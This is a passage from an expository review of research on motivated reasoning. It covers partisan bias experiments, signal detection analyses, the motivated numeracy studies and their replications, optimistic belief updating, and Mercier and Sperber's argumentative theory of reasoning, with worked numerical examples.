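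Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026), in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, did something similar with group loyalty. Democrats and Republicans read different newspapers and know different facts, so a Democrat who accepts a claim that flatters Democrats may just be better informed about it. To remove this difference, the experimenters created new groups. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, they gave more than 600 Americans a sham personality test and then randomly assigned them to Team Spain, Team Greece or no team. Participants then judged statements as true or false. Some favoured Spain, such as the claim that it has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece, and others favoured Greece.

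The experimenters analysed the answers with signal detection theory, a method from research on perception. It separates two things that a simple count of mistakes would mix together. Truth sensitivity is how well a person tells true statements from false ones. The acceptance threshold is how convincing a statement has to seem before the person calls it true. Let H be the share of true statements that someone accepts and F the share of false ones. The usual formulas are:

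sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 70 per cent becomes about 0.52 and 30 per cent becomes about −0.52.

In an invented example, members of Team Spain accept 70 per cent of the true statements that favour Spain and 50 per cent of the false ones, while members of Team Greece accept 50 per cent and 30 per cent. Both teams have a sensitivity of 0.52, and if half the statements are true, both judge 60 per cent of them correctly. But Team Spain's threshold is −0.26 and Team Greece's is 0.26, so Team Spain's mistakes are more often false statements it accepts, and Team Greece's are more often true statements it rejects.

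In two experiments with 1,411 people, participants had a lower threshold for accepting statements that suited their team than for accepting others, although the teams did not differ in what they knew beforehand. *Randomly assigned to Team Spain, people still believed biased facts about it*, a 2026 news account of the research, adds that team membership made no difference to how well people told true statements from false ones. On that evidence, the new loyalty weakened the separation between preference and belief but did not affect this kind of competence. The students who solved Wason's card puzzle when they disliked the rule did show a difference in competence, but extra thought could help with that puzzle, whereas it is little help in judging a claim about Spanish Nobel Prizes to someone who doesn't know how many there are.

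A similar pattern appears among people with real political loyalties. In *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a registered report (a study whose plan a journal reviews before the results exist), participants judged statements by politicians. How well a statement fitted a person's politics had an effect of about 0.66 on their overall readiness to believe it, but only about 0.08 on their ability to tell true statements from false ones. Participants had their own priors, though, so the 0.66 includes the effect of what they already believed about the subject.

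### Belief or team spirit?

In signal detection theory, we would expect goals to affect the threshold even in a perfectly neutral reasoner. A radiologist who thinks a missed tumour is much worse than an unnecessary biopsy should call more scans suspicious, without believing that tumours are more common. Similarly, a member of Team Spain who has no idea whether a statement is true may tick "true" out of team spirit. That would be a choice about what to answer, so it would not be evidence against separation, which concerns what people conclude.

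Paying people for correct answers is one way to check whether they believe what they say. In earlier experiments, payment often greatly reduced partisan differences over published statistics and headlines that fact-checkers had already debunked, which suggests that some of those answers were insincere. In *Partisan belief in new misinformation is resistant to accuracy incentives*, Stein, Keuschnigg and van de Rijt (2024) suspected that unfamiliar claims would be different, because people who cannot recall a known answer have to form a belief on the spot. They asked 1,344 American conservatives and liberals to judge 20 politically sensitive statements, and the partisan bias persisted when participants were paid for accuracy. The participants probably believed their answers, but they had real political views, so the experiment cannot rule out prior beliefs as the cause of the bias. The Team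 Spain experiment does rule them out, although it leaves some doubt about whether the answers were sincere.

*Novel Social Identities Shape Belief in True and False Information* reports three experiments with 1,459 participants that help with the problem of party cues. The experimenters put people in arbitrary groups and showed them statements endorsed by members of their own group or another one. People tended to trust their own group's members more, and so to believe what they endorsed, even though an arbitrary group has no record of being right. When the experimenters made some participants feel socially excluded, they believed the other group's statements less, but their belief in their own group's statements did not fall in the same way. The wish to belong seems to have changed whom people trusted. Someone whose trust has shifted like this may still reason properly from what she hears,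 just as the house buyer could do her sums correctly after deciding that damp meters are unreliable.

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022) asked 1,116 people to identify visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants identified the threatening patterns less accurately, and the effect grew as the patterns became harder to make out. Few people have a prior opinion about abstract patterns, and group loyalty plays no part in the task. The lower accuracy could again come from a change of threshold rather than from fear making people see worse. If participants leaned towards reporting the harmless pattern whenever they were unsure, they would miss more of the threatening patterns and get more of the harmless ones right.

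### Rating the methods before seeing the result

Celniker and Ditto (2024), in *Of preferences and priors*, used real political issues in four experiments with 4,010 participants. Some participants rated a study's methods before learning its result, and others rated them afterwards. The early ratings serve as a benchmark because people can't mark a study down for an unwelcome result they haven't seen.

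Celniker's dissertation describes two of these experiments in detail. In one, 466 people read about a comparison of murder rates in ten pairs of neighbouring states, where only one state in each pair had the death penalty. They rated features of the comparison, such as the sample size and the measure of violent crime, on seven-point scales. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty gave practically the same ratings when they did not yet know the result. The other participants had already learned that murder rates were lower in the death-penalty state in eight of the ten pairs. In this group, each extra point of support for the death penalty, also on a seven-point scale, was associated with a rating 0.26 points higher, a difference of about 1.6 points between the strongest opponents and the strongest supporters.

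Most of the gap came from people who disliked the result. Opponents who knew the result rated the methods clearly lower than equally strong opponents who rated them blind, while knowing the result hardly affected supporters' ratings. After learning the result, opponents who had rated the methods blind also found the study more credible than the other opponents did, perhaps because it was harder to dismiss work they had already called decent.

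This rules out the possibility that the two sides simply prefer different research methods, but it does not by itself rule out an effect of priors. Anna and Ben would both have given the study a 0.7 chance of being sound before they knew its result, but afterwards Anna would give it 0.78 and Ben 0.55. Their priors even produce the lopsided pattern, since Ben's estimate falls by 0.15 and Anna's rises by only 0.08. Celniker replies that people cannot infer a study's quality from its result when they are asked about specific features, such as sample size. But participants' ratings of the different features were closely related, so many of them may have formed one general impression of the study and used it to rate every feature.

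Celniker and Ditto tried to measure wishes and beliefs separately. At the start, they asked people how much they supported a policy and, separately, how effective they thought it was. For the death penalty, the two answers were strongly correlated, at 0.72. When Celniker put both into one analysis, belief in deterrence still affected the ratings of people who knew the result, while the separate effect of support fell just short of statistical significance. The death penalty experiment therefore gives better evidence for an effect of prior beliefs than for an effect of wishes.

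The other experiment had the opposite result. In it, 463 people read about a study in which trigger warnings (notices that a text contains distressing material) made students more anxious. Among those who knew this result, supporters of trigger warnings rated the methods lower, and their prior beliefs about how effective the warnings were did not explain the lower ratings. From all four experiments, Celniker and Ditto concluded that preferences and prior beliefs each had an independent effect.

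This is some of the best evidence that wishes influence reasoning about real political issues, but it rests on a statistical adjustment. If a single question measures someone's belief imprecisely, the adjustment removes only part of the belief's effect. Because belief and support are correlated, the rest can look like an effect of support, and blinding cannot correct for that. Supporting a policy is also not quite the same as wanting it to work, since someone who opposes executions on religious grounds may not care whether they deter anyone.

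### News that should teach nothing about its source

In *The Fake News Effect* (2020), the economist Michael Thaler neutralised priors without inventing new groups. The problem with Anna and Ben was that they expected different results. If both had thought the policy as likely to work as to fail, they would have learned nothing about the quality of the study from its result, and both would have stayed at 0.7. Thaler put all his participants in this position.

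He first found out each person's median guess for a factual question, meaning the number they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose a woman's median for the share of a country's residents who were born abroad is 14 per cent. A source of unknown reliability then tells her that the true figure is higher. If the source is right with probability *a*, she should put the chance of its saying "higher" at 0.5 × *a* + 0.5 × (1 − *a*), which equals 0.5 whatever *a* is. A truthful source and a lying one are equally likely to give her this message, so it should not affect how much she trusts the source.

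Thaler found that people's trust did depend on the message, in ways that fitted their politics. The evidence covered immigration, income mobility, crime, racial discrimination, gender, climate change and gun laws. Each message is tailored to the person who receives it, so moderates and partisans with extreme opinions face the same test. A person who already believes that immigration is very high, for example, will have a high median.

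The method relies on people reporting their true medians. If the woman says 14 per cent but suspects that the figure is higher, she has good reason to trust a source that agrees with her suspicion. People on both sides might shift their guesses towards a respectable-sounding number, and they would then look motivated even if they had no wishes. A wish may also have affected the medians themselves years earlier, and Thaler's test would miss that part of its influence.

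### Good news and bad news

Other research examines how people revise their opinions about their own futures. Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, asked people to estimate their chances of suffering misfortunes such as cancer or robbery, told them the average risk for people in similar circumstances, and then asked again. Participants changed their estimates more when the average was lower than their own figure than when it was higher, so they apparently learned more from good news than from bad.

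Shah, Harris and colleagues argued in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating* (2016) that this result was a statistical artefact. One difficulty is deciding what counts as good news. Suppose a woman who has never smoked thinks that the average risk of lung cancer is 10 per cent and that her own is 3 per cent. She learns that the average is really 6 per cent. A researcher who compares this figure only with her estimate of her own risk will class it as bad news, because 6 is more than 3. But the disease is less common than she thought, and if her reasons for thinking herself below average are as good as before, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate of her own risk to about 1.7 per cent. The researcher will then record that she became more optimistic after bad news.

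Shah and colleagues showed with simulations that unbiased reasoners could produce the supposed optimism. When they compared real participants with a Bayesian standard in five experiments, they found no evidence of optimistic bias. Garrett and Sharot (2017) replied in *Optimistic update bias holds firm* that the simulated reasoners did not resemble actual participants and that the critics' experiments had confounds. After correcting for the confounds, they found optimistic updating about pleasant events as well, and reported that people followed Bayes' rule more closely after good news than after bad.

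Later evidence favours the critics' view of the method. Burton and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, ran three versions of the procedure using events that people had no particular reason to hope for or fear. They found lopsided updating anyway, and the results varied with the sample and the method of analysis. People may still be optimistic about their health, but this test cannot show it, because it also gives a positive result when people have nothing to wish for.

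### Can a wish work through correct updating?

All these experiments assume that wishful thinking violates Bayes' rule. *Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible* (Melnikoff and Strohminger, 2024) proposes that it need not. On this account, two people with identical priors but opposing goals can look at the same evidence, update correctly and reach opposite conclusions, because each person's goal produces a feeling that serves as extra information.

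The feeling that matters is called an affective prediction error, which is the gap between how good a person expected to feel and how good they do feel. Suppose one manager's job is to get an applicant hired and another's is to get her rejected. A reference letter arrives that is a little better than expected. The first manager feels a small lift and the second a small disappointment, and each takes the feeling as a sign of what the applicant is like. The letter itself is evenly balanced, and both managers start at even odds that the applicant is good. If the first treats his lift as twice as likely with a good applicant as with a bad one, and the second treats her disappointment as twice as likely with a bad applicant as with a good one, then without any error in arithmetic, they end with probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 that the applicant is good.

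Melnikoff and Strohminger supported the model with five studies. Borghi and Shankar (2025), in *A Comment on "Bayesianism and Wishful Thinking are Compatible"*, called the evidence compelling and described the feelings as hidden information signals. If the account is right, wishes can supply some of the input to belief updating but cannot affect the updating process itself.

Separation would still fail. Both managers read the same letter, and they disagree because they want different things. Counting each manager's feelings as part of the evidence could rescue separation, but then almost any wishful conclusion would pass, since people who want something usually have feelings about it. The feelings are also poor evidence. A manager's disappointment depends on the job he or she happened to get, and someone who remembered that would give it little weight. The account does change the likely remedy.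 Teaching the managers to follow Bayes' rule would be useless, but reminding them where their feelings came from might help.

### Which results count against separation

The death penalty ratings, the pooled correlation and the studies of personal risk could all have come out as they did even if wishes never affected a conclusion, so they cannot show whether separation holds. The experiments with the invented enzyme, the Spanish and Greek teams, the arbitrary groups, the threatening patterns and Thaler's news are better tests, because they use chance or the person's own median to control for the prior. Their weaknesses differ. Team spirit might explain some of the true-or-false answers but not the patterns, and a misreported median would be a problem only for Thaler. It would be hard to explain all of these results in a single way that doesn't involve wishes, so separation very probably does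 fail in people, at least when the evidence is unclear.

It is much less certain how far reasoning departs from neutrality in ordinary political life. Someone may wish more strongly for the success of a party she has supported for thirty years than for that of a team she joined ten minutes ago, but she also knows far more about the party, and that knowledge may explain much of what looks like loyalty. *Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts* (2025) argues that earlier research does not justify calling partisan motivated reasoning pervasive or inevitable.

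## Do more skilled reasoners show more bias towards their own side?

Suppose a man who checks his tax bills only when they look too high takes a course in bookkeeping. If he goes on checking only the high bills, he will find more of the errors against him, and his idea of what he has owed will be even further from the truth. The course would help only if he also used it on the bills he likes. If people use their skill mainly to defend what they want to believe, a stronger intellect is no more independent of their goals, and may be less so.

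Motivated numeracy is the claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively, to protect their side's beliefs. *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2017) tested it against a more hopeful view, called the science comprehension thesis. This view holds that people disagree about gun laws or climate change because many of them cannot interpret the evidence and rely on quick impressions. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker and colleagues, 2020) points out that people who are bad with numbers may also be especially likely to read data as agreeing with them, because they lack the skill to read it correctly. Either way, opponents who are good with numbers should disagree less than opponents who are bad with them.

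Kahan and his colleagues favoured a different view, the identity-protective cognition thesis. One voter's opinion about climate change has no effect on the climate, but her friends may trust her less if she disagrees with them. She therefore has more to gain from agreeing with them than from being right, and being good with numbers helps her find support for what they believe. Opponents who are good with numbers should therefore disagree more than those who are not. Kahan and colleagues thought this happened only on the few factual questions that have come to signal group membership. Americans do not split along party lines over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections, for example.

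### A table about skin cream

The experimenters gave 1,111 American adults a nine-question test of numeracy, meaning both the ability to use numbers and the habit of thinking carefully about them. The average score was 3.7. Some participants then read about a trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Researchers had given the cream to one group of patients but not to another, and two weeks later had counted how many in each group had got better or worse. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), who reused the problem in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, show one version of the results:

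| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or more likely to get worse than people who didn't.

Most people take one of two shortcuts, both of which suggest that the cream works. Some compare 223 with 75 and notice that far more users got better than got worse. This ignores the untreated patients, whose rashes often cleared up too. Others compare 223 with 107 and notice that more users than non-users got better. This ignores the fact that more than twice as many patients used the cream as didn't.

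To get the right answer, one has to compare the proportion of each group that got better:

Used the cream: 223 / (223 + 75) = 223 / 298 ≈ 74.8 per cent

Did not use it: 107 / (107 + 21) = 107 / 128 ≈ 83.6 per cent

Patients who used the cream were about 9 percentage points less likely to recover, so it made rashes worse. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so in their version the cream worked and the shortcuts wrongly suggested that it didn't.

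The problem is hard, and 59 per cent of participants across the whole experiment got it wrong, which is worse than chance. When the problem was about skin cream, high numeracy clearly helped. Only 48 per cent of people in the top half on numeracy answered correctly, but 75 per cent of those in roughly the top tenth did. Participants' politics made no noticeable difference in this version.

### The same numbers about guns

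The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. One row was for cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and the other for cities that had not. The columns gave the number of cities where crime had risen and the number where it had fallen. The experimenters assumed that liberal Democrats would like the ban to have reduced crime and that conservative Republicans would like it to have increased crime.

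The raw counts are misleading, so a table that supports a person's side looks at first as if it contradicts it. A liberal Democrat who reads that crime rose in 223 of the cities with a ban and fell in only 75 will at first think the ban failed. But if she works out the proportions, she finds that crime fell in 25.2 per cent of the cities with a ban and in only 16.4 per cent of those without one, so the evidence favours the ban. A conservative Republican looking at the same table immediately sees an answer he likes and has no reason to continue. If Kahan and colleagues were right, she would do the division if she could, but he would not, however skilled he was.

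The results fitted this prediction. The experimenters used a statistical model to compare a person who had answered seven of the numeracy questions correctly with one who had answered three. The extra chance of reading the gun table correctly, with its margin of error, was as follows:

| Reader and true result | Advantage of the more numerate person, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Conservative Republican, ban increased crime (congenial) | 21 (±16) |
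| Liberal Democrat, ban reduced crime (congenial) | 32 (±20) |
| Conservative Republican, ban reduced crime (uncongenial) | 3 (±16) |
| Liberal Democrat, ban increased crime (uncongenial) | 11 (±20) |

Numeracy helped people reach a conclusion they liked but gave them little or no reliable help in reaching one they disliked. As a result, partisans whose side the table supported were more likely to read it correctly than partisans whose side it contradicted, by 25 points among the less numerate and 45 points among the more numerate. Even in the top tenth on numeracy, only 57 per cent read the gun tables correctly.

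The evidence that skill widens the gap is the 20-point difference between 45 and 25, which the experiment did not measure very precisely. The margin of error was 16 points, so the difference could have been as small as 4. About 110 participants scored seven or more on numeracy, and only about half of those would have seen a gun table.

Unexpectedly, participants of average politics and numeracy were 26 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when it showed that the ban had increased crime than when it showed a decrease. Kahan and colleagues suggested that many people on both sides expected a ban to fail. If so, prior beliefs also influenced how people read the table. The experiment did not measure those beliefs separately from political identity.

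### What would count as a replication?

In *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) reported that their participants were biased towards their own side but that the more numerate ones were not more biased. Kahan objected to their claim to have failed to replicate his result. In an email he later published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), he told them that their study differed from his in the number of participants and in their spread of numeracy and political views. *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on his research group's website, also used their paper as an example of how replication can go wrong.

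Ballarini and Sloman had only 55 participants, a small sample for testing whether the gap widens with numeracy. That test requires comparing more and less numerate people, both on tables that support their political views and on tables that contradict them. This makes at least four groups, with about 14 people in each. The participants must also differ enough in numeracy and politics. If they were all highly numerate and left-wing, the study could not show the effect even if it were real. Kahan and Peters repeated the original experiment with 1,596 people and reported finding the effect again.

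Connor and colleagues gave the problem to 746 people, most of them British. The political version was about whether a stricter entry policy for immigrants had increased or decreased radicalisation. Participants whose worldview fitted the correct answer were more likely to find it, but this advantage was no larger among the more numerate. Kahan's objection applies here too, though less strongly. The experimenters had planned for 1,600 participants but ran out of money. Their numeracy test was also rather easy, with an average score of 5.4 out of 7, so it did not distinguish well between good and very good reasoners. And every participant had to spend ten minutes researching the topic online first, which might have changed how they approached the table.

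Connor and colleagues nevertheless wrote that they had reproduced the motivated numeracy effect. They meant the gap between congenial and uncongenial problems, whereas Ballarini and Sloman meant the widening of that gap with skill. Anyone counting successful replications therefore has to check which of the two each team found. Connor and colleagues listed four successes in 2020, including Kahan and Peters's own. In 2023, another team counted one independent success, six failures and three mixed results.

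*A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Persson and colleagues, was the largest of these experiments, with 3,000 participants. It did not find that numeracy generally increased the effect of political ideology on people's answers.

### Five topics and a better sample

The team that made the less favourable count then ran an experiment to meet Kahan's objection. He had argued that only a large sample representing the full range of ordinary Americans could show the effect, and that small samples of easily recruited volunteers might miss it. For *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) recruited 2,355 people, twice the original sample, from AmeriSpeak, a panel whose members are selected at random from the American population. They consulted one of the original experimenters, who agreed that the panel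 was representative enough.

They kept the four numbers from the original table but used five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxation. Each participant gave an opinion on one topic, took a nine-question numeracy test and then read a table about that topic.

The main question was whether numeracy and congeniality interacted, meaning that the effect of one depends on the other. In an invented example, less numerate people solve 40 per cent of congenial problems and 30 per cent of uncongenial ones, while more numerate people solve 60 and 50 per cent. The more numerate do better on both kinds of problem, but both groups show a bias of 10 points, so the interaction is zero. If the more numerate had solved 60 and 30 per cent instead, their bias would be 30 points, the interaction would be 20 points, and numeracy would have helped only on congenial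 problems.

Stagnaro and colleagues found that participants' bias towards their own side barely changed with numeracy. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics. The same increase in numeracy raised the chance of a correct answer by 11.1 points on these congenial problems and 11.0 points on uncongenial ones. The estimated interaction between numeracy and congeniality was 0.002, or a fifth of a percentage point, and it was close to zero for both liberal Democrats and conservative Republicans.

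The result for gun control, the original topic, is even harder for Kahan's view to explain. People with below-average numeracy were 19 points more likely to be right when the answer was congenial, while for people with above-average numeracy the difference was only 2 points and could easily have been due to chance. The science comprehension thesis predicts this pattern. However, the pattern may be an accident of dividing the sample into five, because the interaction for guns was not statistically significant. Taxation showed a trend in Kahan's direction, but it was not significant either.

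An experiment on climate change also gives little support to the idea that skill increases bias. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change*, participants judged two fictitious studies, and the more numerate participants treated the two more equally. The experimenters found no significant effect of numeracy on how far people leaned towards their own attitude, but their data were too weak to rule one out.

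### Skill in defence of a prior belief

People who share a political identity do not all believe the same things, so skilled reasoners might be defending their own opinions rather than their party's. Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, looked at both possibilities. They recruited 1,000 American adults online and gave each one either the skin cream problem or the gun problem. Beforehand, they asked each person whether the cream (or gun control) was likely to make things better or worse.

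The planned test, which used political identity, showed no motivated numeracy. An unplanned analysis using prior attitude instead showed that the more numerate people were, the more it helped them if the correct answer agreed with what they already thought. Political identity correlated only 0.24 with opinions about guns in this sample, so a test based on identity could have missed an effect of belief.

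The same thing happened with skin cream, which is not a political issue. About 57 per cent of participants expected a new cream to make rashes worse and 38 per cent expected it to make them better, but few can have cared much which was true. If the skin cream result is sound, skilled people defend beliefs that have nothing to do with loyalty to a group, and what looks like an effect of wishes in the gun problem may be an effect of prior beliefs.

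There are reasons to doubt this study. On the skin cream problem, participants were right 37 per cent of the time when the answer agreed with their attitude and 61 per cent when it did not. More numerate people also did worse than others on both tables in which the correct answer was that crime or rashes had decreased. Both results are surprising for a test in which skill with numbers should lead to the right answer, so something about the task or the participants may have distorted the answers. Stagnaro and colleagues, who had a larger and more representative sample, found that numeracy did not change the effect of prior beliefs.

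Yu and Opfer had more success making the problem easier. When they drew the numbers as two lines of equal length, each divided in proportion to the good and bad outcomes, 56 per cent of people answered correctly, compared with 43 per cent of those who saw a table. The lines helped about as much with guns as with skin cream. Much of people's difficulty with the gun table therefore seems to be ordinary difficulty with fractions.

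### Checking the sum

In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue that even if skill did widen the gap, Kahan and colleagues' explanation for it would not involve motivated reasoning.

Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight depending on whether it suits one's group. But the numerate liberal who is alarmed by the gun table doesn't do this. She suspects that the alarming answer may be wrong, does the division and gets the right result, as she would with the skin cream table. Her politics gave her a motive to reason, but did not distort the reasoning. The numerate conservative doesn't distort any evidence either. He takes a common shortcut and stops there because he likes the answer.

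Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also point out that numerate people often do the division in the skin cream problem, where nothing threatens them, so the absence of a threat cannot be why the conservative stops. Some commentators have suggested that skilled people see that the correct answer is threatening and avoid it by not using their skill, but the conservative would have to do the division first to know that the answer was threatening. Perhaps people avoid calculating on political topics because they fear what they might find. That would be a motive not to reason, and less numerate people could have it too.

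The objection seems right on Kahan's own definition, but it matters less for goal-neutrality. If a numerate partisan did the division only when his first impression of a table was unwelcome, like a patient who repeats a medical test only after bad news, his beliefs would lean towards his own side after enough tables. Separation would then have failed, whether or not one calls the process motivated reasoning.

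The objection weakens the inference that wishes cause the numeracy effect even more. Someone who expects gun bans to work, but has no stake in whether they do, may also check a table that seems to show the opposite, simply because it is surprising. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre add that more numerate people may be better informed, and so may have good grounds for doubting a surprising study. The gap could therefore widen with skill even if the reasoners had no wishes about the answer.

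### How uneven is the competence?

Ordinary people with a political stake in the answer are, on average, somewhat more likely to solve the same numerical problem when the solution suits them. The evidence for this gap has held up much better than the evidence that skill widens it. Stagnaro and colleagues found the gap across five topics, and it fell only from 9.3 to 8.1 points when they controlled for what participants already believed about the topic. Connor and colleagues also found a gap in Europe, on a different issue.

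Guessing may explain some of this gap. Suppose that 20 per cent of a group can read the table correctly whatever it is about, and that the rest guess, choosing their own side's answer 56 per cent of the time. The group will get 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.56 = 64.8 per cent of congenial problems right and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.44 = 55.2 per cent of uncongenial ones. The gap of 9.6 points is about the size that Stagnaro and colleagues found. In a more numerate group, where 40 per cent can read the table, the gap would be 7.2 points. Even an experiment with 2,355 people could not reliably tell these two gaps apart. The example is too simple, because real participants also use the misleading shortcuts, but it shows that a group can get fewer uncongenial problems right without reasoning any worse about them. Wason's card puzzle gives better evidence that reasoning itself varies with what people want to believe, because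 students who disliked a rule picked out the card that could refute it.

The best evidence therefore counts modestly against the idea that people reason equally well whether or not the right answer suits their side. It gives little support to the idea that able people are the most biased, but also little reason to hope that ability reduces the bias. If skill helps equally with welcome and unwelcome answers, a course in statistics should bring people on both sides closer to the truth, but they should still do better when the right answer suits their side.

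## Did reasoning evolve for arguing with other people?

Most psychologists who study reasoning have assumed that it exists to help people reach better beliefs and decisions. If so, it is odd that people fail simple logic puzzles and look harder for flaws in evidence they dislike, and that being good with numbers does little to help. Mercier and Sperber (2019) describe a double enigma in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, a summary of their 2017 book. They ask why only humans evolved reason if it is an all-purpose tool for understanding the world, and why it works so much less well than its reputation suggests.

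In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber argued that reasoning evolved mainly for exchanging arguments with other people.

### Intuition and reasoning

The theory covers much less than people usually mean by "reasoning". Mercier and Sperber use the word "inference" for any process that forms a new belief, expectation or plan from information a person already has. Most inference is quick and unconscious. Mercier (2011), in *The Argumentative Theory*, gives the example of a pedestrian who sees a car coming fast and stays on the kerb without thinking of a reason to. Such inferences are intuitive, meaning the person may be aware of the conclusion but not of the process behind it.

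Reasoning, in their sense, happens only when a person considers a conclusion together with a reason for accepting it. The same shopper, buying chocolate spread for the first time, may compare prices and calories and choose a jar because it is cheaper. A well-known puzzle shows both processes at work. A bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. The price that comes to mind for the ball is 10p, and this is an intuitive inference. Someone who then notices that a 10p ball would mean a £1.10 bat, and £1.20 for the pair, has found a reason to reject 10p, so she is reasoning. (The ball costs 5p.)

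Many psychologists divide the mind into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, deliberate System 2 that corrects its mistakes. Mercier and Sperber think the contrast is too sharp, because reasoning depends on intuitions about which reasons are good. Their example is Descartes's "I think therefore I am". Nearly everyone sees at once that thinking is a good reason to accept that one exists, although philosophers still disagree about why the argument works. People can deliberately join many such steps into a long argument, but they accept each step because it seems right.

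On this view, reasoning is a specialised ability, since it only finds reasons and judges how well they support conclusions. But there can be reasons for and against anything, so people can reason about bridges, marriages or prime numbers.

The narrow definition also limits how much of the human intellect the theory can explain. Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, objected that the book attacks a whole field for its account of deliberate reasoning, when many of the field's theories were mainly meant to explain intuitive inference. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Replies to Critics*, answered that their target was the claim, made by several leading psychologists, that System 2 exists to correct intuitions. They added that their theory applies only to reason as they define it. So even if they are right, perception, memory and most everyday inference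 may have evolved for different tasks.

### From talking to arguing

Biologists call an effect of a trait its function if that effect explains why the trait evolved and lasted. A trait can have several functions. Human feet allow people to walk and run, but standing with the whole sole on the ground suits walking better, so Mercier and Sperber call walking the main function of feet. They claim that arguing is the main function of reasoning in the same sense, though they accept that reasoning has other uses.

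Their evolutionary argument starts from people's dependence on one another. Early humans had to communicate a great deal to hunt, gather food and raise children together. Communication lasts only if both sides gain from it, because otherwise speakers would stop talking or listeners would stop listening. Listeners gain by learning something true, while speakers gain by influencing what listeners think or do, which a lie can sometimes achieve as well as the truth.

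Some animal signals are hard to fake. Only a strong stag can grow large antlers, so the antlers are good evidence of strength. Most of what people tell each other is easy to fake, as anyone can say that the figs across the river are ripe. Listeners who believed everything would be easy to exploit, and Mercier and Sperber think that people therefore evolved epistemic vigilance, a set of mechanisms for deciding which messages to believe. Listeners judge the speaker, for example. Children as young as three take some account of whether a person is competent, and between three and six they learn to distrust people who mean harm. Listeners also compare the message with what they already believe, and if the two conflict, they have to reject the message or change their minds.

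But a vigilant listener will sometimes reject a message that is true and useful, which harms him and often the speaker too. If he doesn't trust her word, she can offer him an argument. She starts from something he already accepts and shows him that accepting her conclusion is more consistent than rejecting it. For example, to convince him that the figs across the river are ripe, she might remind him that he saw the parrots crossing at dawn, and that they only go there when the figs are ripe. He can check this against what he knows without trusting her. Improvements in how listeners evaluate arguments then favour speakers who can produce better ones, which in turn favours listeners who are harder to fool.

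A calculation with invented numbers shows how both sides can gain. Suppose 60 per cent of what speakers say is true. A listener gains 10 points by acting on a true message, loses 20 by acting on a false one, and gets nothing if he ignores it. If he believed everything, he would average 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points per message, so he does better to ignore them all, and then nobody has any reason to speak. Now suppose that speakers can find a convincing argument for 80 per cent of their true messages but only 20 per cent of their false ones. If he believes only the messages that come with a convincing argument, he averages:

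0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2

Speakers gain too, because he now believes 56 per cent of their messages instead of none.

The result depends on true messages being easier to argue for. If speakers could also argue convincingly for 80 per cent of their false messages, the listener would lose 1.6 points on average and should stop listening to arguments. So the argumentative theory does not imply that reasoning ignores truth, although people often describe it that way. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who greatly admires the theory, told a seminar that evolution designed reasoning to help us win arguments and not to pursue the truth. That describes only the speaker's half of the exchange. In their response to commentaries on the 2011 paper, Mercier and Sperber said that the idea that reasoning ignores truth was the misunderstanding they most wanted to correct. Listeners want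 to be well informed, and if they could not tell good arguments from bad ones, speakers would have gained nothing by producing good ones.

In one of those commentaries, the psychologist Robert Sternberg imagined two people arguing about whether they are in danger. Both argue well, but a bear kills the one who denies the danger. Sternberg concluded that natural selection must favor reasoning for being correct and cannot favor it for being persuasive. But people usually notice a bear through perception and intuitive inference, and the theory gives no reason to expect those to be biased. And if only one of the two has seen the bear, a good argument from that person might save the other's life.

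### A biased speaker and a fair listener

If reasoning evolved for this kind of exchange, people should be biased when they produce arguments. A speaker who wants to convince someone needs reasons for her own view and against the other person's, and she gains little by looking for reasons against her own. This tendency to favour one's own side is called myside bias, and Mercier and Sperber consider it useful, though most psychologists see it as a flaw. Because it is not a bias towards confirming ideas in general, the same person should quickly find flaws in a view she rejects. The students who solved Wason's card puzzle when they disliked the rule fit this prediction.

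Speakers should also be undemanding about the arguments they produce. In conversation it makes sense to start with the first passable reason that comes to mind. Looking for a better one would be wasted effort if the first one works, and if it fails, the listener will usually say why, which helps the speaker find another. Mercier and Sperber call people "lazy" in this respect, and give the example of a child who learns from experience that "because I want it" is not a good argument for taking something from a brother or sister.

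Listeners should be demanding, because a listener who accepts bad arguments will be misled and one who rejects good arguments will miss useful information. Mercier (2012), in *Some Clarifications About the Argumentative Theory of Reasoning*, therefore expects people to judge other people's arguments about as fairly as they can, responding to the quality of an argument even when they dislike the person making it. For example, a mathematical proof is just as convincing to a competent audience if a dishonest person wrote it.

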